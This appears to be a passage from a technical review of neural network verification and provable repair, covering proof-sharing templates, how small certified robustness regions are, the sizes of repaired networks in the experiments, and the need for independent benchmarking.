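Reusing parts of older proofs could reduce the computation this takes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) study templates. A template is a box of values at an intermediate layer, and the remaining layers provably turn every point in the box into a permitted output. To verify a new region, the verifier computes the region's bounds only as far as the template's layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the proof is complete.

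Suppose a network has seven layers that take equal time to verify, and the templates are placed after the second. If 60% of the new regions fit a template, verification skips 0.6 × 5/7 of the work, or 43%, and runs 1.75 times as fast. If only 10% fit, it runs at most 1.08 times as fast, and the time spent building and searching templates can cancel out that gain.

Das and colleagues found that the share of regions that fit a template varied widely with the network, its training and the property. A template has to allow for every neuron that could be either on or off in any of the regions it covers. If these neurons differ from region to region, the template becomes so large that the verifier can no longer prove the property for it. Their tool, FastCert, predicts when templates will help and leaves them out otherwise. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

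These tests reused proofs across different questions about the same network, not across a network before and after repair. A template depends only on the weights in the layers after it, so it remains valid if the repair changes only earlier layers. ProRepair leaves the last layers unchanged, so templates there would remain valid, and its proxy boxes are themselves such templates. But skipping the last two of seven layers saves at most 2/7 of the work. A repair to the last layer invalidates every template, but the verifier can keep its bounds for all earlier layers, which may save more.

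### A box around one image

A correct proof can still cover very little. A robustness property covers a box around one image, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. Two people's handwritten "7"s usually differ by much more than that in many pixels, so a proof for one doesn't cover the other.

Some boxes are so small that an attacker who can only submit ordinary image files has no image to choose from except the original. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels per pixel, which are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. ProRepair's test with all 784 pixels let each pixel change by only 0.001, and the CIFAR10 boxes that Tao and Thakur used to test PREPARED had a limit of 0.5/255. A program could still produce intermediate values by rescaling an image, and the tests do show that the methods can handle many dimensions.

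A proof can also cover less than the requirement that motivated it. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network on ten flat slices of property 8's five-dimensional region. A point chosen at random from that region has zero probability of lying on any of them. The repaired network still gave the right answer on all 5,466 test points that the original network got right, but that result comes from testing rather than the proof.

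It also matters where the property comes from. Ma and colleagues describe two sources, failures observed in use and requirements written by developers. Observed failures cover only errors that have already happened. Written requirements can cover new situations, but they can also be wrong, as property 2 of the collision-avoidance system was.

### How large the repaired networks are

The largest networks in the experiments described so far depend on the kind of proof:

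| What the proof covers | Method | Network | Parameters | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of 50 listed photographs | APRNN | VGG19 | 143.7 million | One late layer |
| Gradients at up to 200 listed sentences | ProGrad | Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | Last layer |
| Small boxes around 50 images | PREPARED | TinyImageNet classifier | 51.9 million | Last layer |
| Polytopes of rotated digits | APRNN | 9×100 digit network | 150,210 | All layers |

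The first three methods can handle large networks because they treat everything before the edited layer as fixed. The largest network in the table for which a region repair also has to change the early layers has only about 150,000 parameters.

The results for language models are narrow. ProGrad and WARP give guarantees only for listed inputs, and PREPARED's regions for BERT covered only tiny disturbances of at most 66 sentences. Proving that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice would require a mathematical definition of dangerous advice, which none of these methods supplies.

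### Who tested the methods

Most of the evidence comes from people testing their own methods, as Tao, Ma, Chi, Sun and their colleagues all did in their comparisons. Tao and colleagues also wrote their own version of PRDNN so that they could test it and APRNN on the same networks and specifications, and they made some of its calculations faster. They weren't independent of PRDNN either, because Thakur helped to develop both PRDNN and APRNN.

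Differences between the groups' results, such as APRNN's loss of accuracy on digit boxes with 16 free pixels, show why independent tests would help. A neutral comparison would have to specify in advance the images, the layers each method may change and the memory limit, and use a separate verifier to check the repaired networks. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, already provides common benchmarks and time limits. But the benchmarks that Tao and Thakur took from it lack the data needed to measure accuracy, so a repair competition would have to add this data.
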